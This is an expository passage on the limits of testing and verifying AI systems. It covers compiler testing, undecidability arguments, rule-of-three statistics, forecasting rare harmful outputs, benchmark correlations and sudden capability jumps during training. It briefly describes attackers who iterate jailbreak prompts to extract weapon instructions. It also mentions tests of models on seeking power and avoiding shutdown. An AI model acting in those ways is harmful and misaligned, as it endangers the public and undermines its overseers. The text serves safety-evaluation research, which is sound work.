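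In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah published Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers. C's definition leaves the results of some operations open, so Csmith avoids those operations to ensure that each program has only one correct result. The tester translates each program with several compilers, runs the translations and compares the results. If they differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Csmith exposed hundreds of previously unknown bugs, including many in widely used compilers.

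The compiler testers didn't have to work out the right result of any random program. The specification guarantees that correct compilers agree, so a disagreement showed that at least one compiler was wrong. Disagreement between language models doesn't necessarily reveal an error, because two models can write different poems in response to the same request and both poems can be good.

CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a computer-checked proof that it preserves the behaviour of every valid source program. The proof can cover unlimited inputs because all programs are built from a limited number of kinds of parts. Leroy and colleagues proved that the compiler handles each kind correctly and that the result stays correct when the parts are combined. When the Csmith researchers tested CompCert, they found faults in parts of the compiler that the proof did not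 cover, but none of the kind they had found in the central stages of every other compiler they tested.

The programs discussed so far lose their supports in different combinations:

| Program | Can a tester try every input? | Does the code show the boundaries? | Can a tester recognise a wrong output? | Is there a specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten tic-tac-toe player | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
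| Neural network that plays tic-tac-toe | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler | No | Yes | Often, by comparison | Yes |
| General-purpose language model | No | No | For some requests | Only for some tasks |

A program can still be tested when its inputs are unlimited or its network is unreadable. A missing specification is a bigger problem, because random tests, comparisons and proofs all require some statement of what the program should do.

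Testers can still check many of the narrow tasks a general-purpose system performs much as they would check conventional software. If someone asks a language model to write a program that sorts numbers, for example, a tester can run the program on thousands of random lists and check the order each time. But testers have no specification for the rest of what the system might do.

### What the undecidability theorems prove

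Some researchers go further and argue that verifying general AI is mathematically impossible. They often cite a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, call it an ideal tool for proving limits on what people can deduce about AI, "within its assumptions". They also found that some impossibility theorems rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use.

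Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program computes, rather than of its code. It states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide whether any given program has it.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program ever prints the word "attack". Any program M can be put inside a wrapper that runs M silently and prints "attack" if M finishes. By checking the wrapper, the checker could determine whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

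The theorem rules out only a checker that gives a correct yes-or-no answer for every possible program. People can still prove properties of one particular program, as they did for CompCert, or build a checker that returns "don't know" in the hard cases.

The proof also depends on programs that may run forever. A language model with fixed parameters does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and its developer can cap the length of inputs and outputs. With those caps and no randomness, the number of cases to try is finite. Trying 10^100 prompts is infeasible, but because of their number, not because the problem is undecidable. An agent that can write and run its own programs, with no limit on time or memory, is closer to what Rice described.

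Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin studied finite sets of tests in their 1982 paper *Two Notions of Correctness and Their Relation to Testing*. To show that a program is correct, a set of tests has to rule out every incorrect program that might be in its place. If that could be any possible program and the inputs are unlimited, no finite set is enough, because some incorrect program will pass every test and give a wrong answer on another input.

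Budd and Angluin also considered a smaller set of alternatives close to the program under test, such as versions with typical mistakes. They related the search for good tests to the problem of deciding whether two programs are equivalent. For example, with a single alternative, one input where it differs from the correct program is enough to tell them apart, and if there is no such input, no test is necessary. So an adequate set of tests exists. But a method that could find an adequate set for every pair of programs could also decide whether any two programs are equivalent, and no such method is possible.

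A few tests can prove that a program is correct for every input if the tester knows enough about the program. Suppose a tester knows that a program computes a formula of the form a + bx + cx². Right answers at three different values of x then prove that it computes the intended formula for every x, because two different formulas of this form can agree at no more than two values. Nobody has a comparable guarantee about what a large language model computes, so its test results support much weaker conclusions.

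*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) applies these ideas to AI. It argues that no algorithm can certify a sufficiently general AI as safe infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. It uses Rice's theorem for unlimited inputs and Trakhtenbrot's theorem for finite systems. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible statement, whether that statement holds in all finite structures.

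Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle a safety property of one fixed finite structure, though the search may take far too long to carry out, as it does for chess. His main reply is that a general AI may rewrite itself. He proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always determine in advance whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. This result again applies Rice's theorem, this time to the changes, and it still concerns all possible systems at once. He acknowledges that a developer can avoid it by allowing only a small, fixed set of modifications, though this somewhat limits the system's ability to improve itself.

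Gumbau Mezquita also considers repeated testing of a system that answers inputs 0 to 10 correctly and everything above 10 wrongly. When the testers add input 11, the system changes to answer it correctly but still gets everything from 12 upwards wrong. If this repeats with each new input, the system scores 100% at every stage but is never safe. He extends the result to any checker that looks at a finite set of outputs and always approves a system that gets them all correct. He offers the example to show that perfect scores are logically compatible with failure just beyond the tests, not as a likely accident.

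This argument is sound for testing, but it does not cover every kind of verification. The checkers in the theorem see only a system's outputs. A proof like CompCert's also uses the program's code, so it can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The paper's conclusion that every checker that finishes must leave some behaviour unexamined does not account for such proofs.

The paper also uses an unusual definition of generality, under which a system is general only while what it computes keeps changing, and narrow once that stops. A language model with permanently fixed parameters could therefore count as narrow even if it answered questions in every subject. Developers test such models before release, and the result about self-modification does not apply to them as they stand.

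Gumbau Mezquita writes that no general theorem can settle in advance whether a particular system will fail in this way, and he calls it an empirical question about that system's behaviour. It is also possible to prove things about one network on a bounded set of inputs, and researchers have done so for small networks.

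## What a limited number of tests can show

A tester who cannot try every input or prove anything about the program has to rely on a sample. If the tests resemble the program's later uses, a short calculation shows how much the tester can conclude from a sample with no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and a tester tries n uses picked at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, testers reject any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the solution to

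(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

So 3,000 clean tests put the failure rate below about one in a thousand. For a service with ten million uses a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't show that. Bringing the limit down to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests, which equals three days of use. Ten thousand failures would be a nuisance if they were wrong dates in history answers, but a catastrophe if they were usable instructions for a nerve agent.

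### Aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

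Programmers fix faults as they find them, which lowers the failure rate. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this decline using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program at ten inputs a second.

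Testing takes much less time for a system that receives few inputs in real use but can process them quickly in a test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that gets one input a day in use, but ten a second in testing, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Developers of language models have a similar advantage, because they can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also decide whether each output is right, which often takes longer than producing it, and this may well be true of language models.

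Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, by asking what a clean record implies about the future. A tester who has watched a system run for some time without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should expect only about an even chance that it will run as long again. The same reasoning works for separate tests. If the tester starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean tests the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or roughly one half. After 3,000 clean tests, for example, there is about an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean. A stronger claim needs another kind of evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

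Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

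That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving at the human death rate. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to compare their rates with those of human drivers. If the cars' death rate were ten times lower, estimating it with the same precision would require ten times as many miles.

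### When tests don't resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. Driving a car 275 million miles in dry weather does not show that it is safe in snow. The assumption is often reasonable for a narrow system. A company that prices parcels can test its program on last year's parcels, and next year's will probably be much the same.

A general-purpose system has no settled pattern of use, because its users keep finding new things to do with it. The ADeLe Team, a research group, argues that an average benchmark score is useful only if the test conditions match the conditions of use, and that this is no longer true of general-purpose AI. The team recommends replacing average scores with more detailed profiles.

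Developers can narrow the gap by testing on prompts from a trial release or from past conversations. OpenAI does something like this with its "deployment simulation", which estimates how often a model will behave in a given way on realistic prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation becomes less informative as the behaviour becomes rarer, as the rule of three would suggest. The paper also introduces RareTrap, which estimates how often prompts cause a model to use extreme amounts of computing resources. Across 12 models, the estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts as well as with the model. A failure rate therefore describes a model on a particular population of prompts, and is incomplete unless the developer reports both.

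People who search for failures make the problem much worse. Suppose one prompt in a million gets a model to explain how to build a weapon. A tester who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 99.7% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and most ordinary users will never see a failure either. An attacker can keep changing the prompt until something works, then reuse that prompt and publish it for others. The model's failure rate for that attacker may end up close to 100%. Similarly, anyone who knew the right pair of numbers could trigger the Pentium's division fault at will.

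### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only one fact from each test, whether the model passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses on the first attempt might get a harmful answer on the thousandth. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its "elicitation probability". A model will usually pass a single test on a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 50, but that prompt is far more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

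The forecast is about the worst prompts, because these account for much of the risk. It relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
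3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger n to estimate the worst prompt in a larger set.

If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Here is an invented example in which that factor is 0.75. The tester has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others:

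| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p of the worst prompt | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

Low probabilities can also add up over many prompts. If 100,000 users each send a prompt with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

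Jones and colleagues tested the method on instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, they had a model generate 100,000 prompts designed to extract the instructions. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling whole answers.

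The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

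In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key ingredient or step. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. Its forecasts were fairly accurate on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it would do in practice.

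These results are useful, but the method needs test prompts from the same population as the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's answers. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test, whereas deployed models may answer billions of queries a day. The line also depends on only ten points, so an unlucky sample can tilt it, and 1,000 prompts may include none from the part of the distribution that matters. Testers also have to name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method cannot assess a danger that nobody has listed.

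Another approach makes failures more common, then corrects for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create a less safe version. If the less safe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give it, the original's rate is one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. By the rule of three, 500 clean samples from the original model would show only that the rate was below about 60 in 10,000. But each estimate covers a single prompt, so the tester still has to choose the prompts.

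### Abilities that rise together

Test results can also be evidence about tasks outside the population the tests came from. Teachers can learn a good deal about what else students can do from a few dozen questions, because abilities are correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. If results never generalized in this way, Yampolskiy's "infinite test surface" would be a very strong objection, because any finite set of tests would cover almost none of it.

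AI models show the same pattern more strongly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories. Studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

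Principal component analysis measures how well a single number could replace all the scores. It finds the weighted sum of the scores, called the first component, that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the models differ. Each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied this method to 77 models and a set of common benchmarks in general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other subjects. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, compared with typically 40–60% in human intelligence tests. The first three together captured about 97%, and the researchers interpreted them as general ability, reasoning and programming.

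Ruan and colleagues also used simple benchmarks to predict how well models would perform as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. They predicted GPT-4's results accurately using only data from weaker models. The agent tasks looked quite different from the benchmark questions, so the prediction was like a teacher using an exam to judge how a student will do on other kinds of work.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, measured how few questions are needed to predict a model's scores. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their program gives a new model one question at a time and uses each answer to choose the next. It favours questions the model has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, because an answer that is almost certain in advance reveals little. Other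 things being equal, such a question provides about 25 times as much information as one the model has a 99% chance of answering correctly. After only 16 questions, the program predicted a model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

This is the best evidence that a few tests can reveal a lot, and it applies directly to Yampolskiy's nine-month example. A model that had become superior to all humans in all domains would excel at nearly any test. A developer who ran even a handful during training would notice, as long as the tests were hard enough and the model was trying.

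Although the new model had not attempted the 112 tasks, 55 earlier models had, and the program used their answers to estimate how hard each question was and which abilities it required. The program could not have made the same prediction for a task that no model had tried. The main analysis also left out models that reason at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the results extend to them.

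### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses these correlations to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which resembles item-response theory. Educational testers developed that theory to compare students who had sat different exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy exam, and testers can tell which student is better if enough other students have taken both exams.

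Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

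| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating two models near 145, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

A computer searches for the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and values of α that best fit all the scores at once, and gives a range of plausible values for each. Only the differences between models are meaningful, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because a score close to 0% or 100% gives little information about its capability.

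Anyone who knows a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty can predict the model's score without running the benchmark. Epoch AI's index can also track progress over years in which individual benchmarks come into and go out of use. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", a measure of the length of task a model can complete. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which makes a model look more capable than it is.

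### How strong the common factor is

Later studies have mostly confirmed that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the 96 of 421 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79.

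Part of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 is worse than a 2026 model at everything, so including both will produce high correlations even if models of the same age have quite different strengths. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from about 75% to 60%. In an earlier study by Kearns, adjusting for model size reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually compares it with others from the past year, so the lower figures are probably more relevant.

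The remaining differences carry some information too. Zhu hid each benchmark's scores in turn and predicted them from the other benchmarks. With the most accurate prediction methods, three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one did, both on tests of paid professional work and on the other benchmarks.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the common factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. This is only weak evidence, because the last group has four models. Krakauer also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test.

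Epoch AI's data look less uniform when the benchmarks are more varied. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured only about half the variance in scores. The second component favoured models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, though it was barely distinguishable from noise. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

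Epoch describes two possible explanations for the main factor. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on many unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

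In a deep world, a few benchmarks would be informative about abilities that nobody has measured. In a contingent world, they would be informative only about abilities that developers had been improving at the same time, and an unintended by-product of training might not follow the pattern at all. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, to see if the scores still follow the main factor, but outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

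### One unusual skill

Even a very strong common factor allows exceptions. Suppose it explains 80% of the variance in every ability. A model's score on an ability will then typically differ from what the factor predicts by √0.2, or about 0.45, standard deviations of the scores across models. If these differences follow a bell curve, a model of average general ability will be at least 1.4 standard deviations above average on about one ability in a thousand, which would put it in the top 8% of models for that ability. On about one ability in a million, it would be in the top 2%.

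These are mild surprises, and they support Fridman's doubt that a model's undiscovered abilities would be orders of magnitude greater than its known ones. But the calculation assumes that unmeasured abilities vary in the same way as those that benchmarks measure, and some systems clearly don't fit a bell curve. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Similarly, a savant who can multiply 20-digit numbers would barely affect the correlations in a school's exam results, so those correlations would still be an excellent guide to the other students but not to the savant.

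Exams also work for people partly because examiners are people and know roughly which skills go together. Barnett and Thiergart argue that AI systems may have very different cognitive profiles because they learn from different data in different ways. Models that do well on graduate-level science questions still do badly on some tasks that almost everyone finds easy, so knowing which skills go together in people is a poor guide to what else a model can do.

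Averages are especially bad at revealing a single exceptional skill. If an AI model's score on one test out of 100 jumps from 10% to 90%, its average rises by only 0.8 percentage points. An item-response model with one capability number is no better at revealing the jump, because it treats the gap between the expected and actual score as noise. The individual test score would reveal it, but only if one of the 100 tests measured that skill.

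Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general index leaves out, so a developer worried about hacking can look at results on hacking instead of inferring a system's hacking ability from its general ability.

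## How ability changes within a single training run

Benchmark comparisons usually involve finished models. Yampolskiy's nine-month example is about one model that becomes dangerous partway through training, so the most relevant evidence is the scores developers have published for checkpoints during training. Companies seldom publish these for their strongest models. Most of the published scores come from games, small models and a few open projects.

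### AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

AlphaZero's improvement during training is among the fastest on record. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program only the rules of chess, so it began by playing random moves. After four hours and 300,000 training steps, it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. A separate copy trained on shogi (Japanese chess) surpassed that game's champion program in less than two hours. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games for the program to learn from.

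The researchers could follow the whole rise because chess is easy to score. The rules determine who won each game, and the Elo rating system turns the results into a number. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% in their games. The scale has no maximum, so it still works for a program that plays better than any human. The researchers could have stopped the run when the program reached the level of a good club player. Nobody has an equally easy and objective way to score skill at persuading people or designing a pathogen.

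In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar curve for a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training an existing base model by reinforcement learning alone, mainly by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems. Over 10,400 training steps, the model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, and finished well above the average human competitor. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final score as 71.0%, the figure DeepSeek first reported.) *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the run took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used in pre-training.

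At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, which caused a sharp rise in both the model's score and the length of its answers. A test run just before that step would soon have been out of date. DeepSeek also describes an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began to write "wait" more often while rechecking its work. This change in how the model reasoned does not necessarily mean that its accuracy changed abruptly too.

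### Smoother runs since then

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems they had held back. The share it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share solved after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation at which half of the total gain has been made, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second half. However, the fit leaves out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and some other training methods became unstable early on. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that smooth curves fitted the scores in its runs. After training on mathematics, the fit was very close for a mathematics test and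 somewhat looser for a programming test.

Some recent gains have been much smaller than R1-Zero's. In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning raised one model's score on AIME 2026 from about 33% to 37% and another's from about 30% to 38%. Both models had already learned to break problems into steps during mid-training, a stage of training on selected data between pre-training and post-training.

Mid-training can itself produce a large rise. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open family of models, on a test of writing instructions for practical tasks. These are some of the results for the version with seven billion parameters:

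| Point in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, step 9,000 | 0.09 |
| Pre-training, step 93,000 | 4.74 |
| Pre-training, step 371,000 | 7.66 |
| End of pre-training, step 928,646 | 10.43 |
| After mid-training | 22.29 |
| After post-training | 27.36 |

Anyone extrapolating from the pre-training scores would have expected far less than 22. This rise, like the change in R1-Zero's answer length, came when the developers changed something, so they at least knew when to look for it.

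### How small improvements produce sudden success

A model can also improve steadily at each step of a task and still seem to learn the whole task suddenly. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^50. It completes a task of ln 0.5 / ln p steps half the time.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step task | Task length with 50% success |
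|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 98% | 36% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | about 60% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 693 steps |

A small improvement on a test of single steps, from 98% to 99%, doubles the length of task the model can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this calculation to argue that progress on long tasks can be rapid even while progress on short questions slows. The calculation is crude because it ignores that real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, which raises the success rate, and that an early mistake can make later ones more likely, which lowers it.

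The calculation also doesn't show how quickly the change happens. To go from 5% to 95% success on the 50-step task, the model must cut its error rate per step from about 5.8% to 0.1%, a factor of nearly 60. That would take about six months if the error rate halved every month, or six weeks if it halved every week. So the arithmetic explains well why an ability can stay invisible for a long time, but a leap within one run also requires the error rate per step to fall quickly.

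### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much of the argument about "emergent" abilities is about this arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined them as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much computation did far better.

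GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later passed the test using the same general design and much more computation.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps come from the scoring rule. If a sum has a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gives a fully correct answer about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it does so 59% of the time. If the tester counts wrong digits instead, the average falls from 2.5 to 0.5, in proportion to the model's improvement.

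They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic this way and the jumps disappeared. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. (A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of failing all of 100 attempts.) They also looked at the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they made image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

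This is strong evidence that many reported jumps were artefacts. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated it when they found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) fell even while accuracy stayed flat. But both groups mostly compared separate finished models of different sizes, so neither could say much about what happens between two checkpoints of the same model.

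In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them about every 43 billion tokens during training. On eight of 12 data sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and mathematics word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, the flat stretch remained even when Du and colleagues used a continuous score, the probability the model gave to the right answer. But once the loss fell below that level, the scores rose gradually.

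Chance also affects whether a network gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then tested the networks on sums longer than any in training. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that succeeded and another that failed, with few in between, and the split remained under a continuous score. The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. A chart with one network per size could therefore show a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on chance.

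They found a similar split in 80 copies of a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that were partly reset and then retrained on a mixture that included some MMLU questions. The failing group scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because those copies had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format. The difference between the copies is real, but it is a poor example of a sudden gain in knowledge.

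*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner examples. The study used Pythia, a family of small open models, with ten training runs at each size and 154 saved checkpoints per run. When a model had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing varied with the random seed, and some of the smallest models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

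The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability. The leap is therefore very unlikely to be an artefact of scoring, at least for that task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

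For safety, a jump caused by the scoring rule can matter as much as any other. A hacker who gets 49 of 50 necessary steps right has not broken in, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that measures the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, notes that people usually care about the all-or-nothing score, and that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues' result still helps testers who know which task worries them, because they can count completed steps long before the model completes the whole task.

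### Grokking and its early signs

The most dramatic late jumps occur in "grokking", which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. A small network memorises its training examples, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets nearly all of the new ones right.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

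The finished network turned each number into a rotation around a circle and added the rotations, using five main frequencies. Once the researchers knew this, they could go back through the run and measure how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how badly it did without them. Both measures moved steadily before the jump. They divide the run into three phases:

1. The network memorises the training pairs.
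2. It gradually builds the general method while still relying on memory.
3. Weight decay, a training rule that pushes parameters towards zero, clears away the memorised answers.

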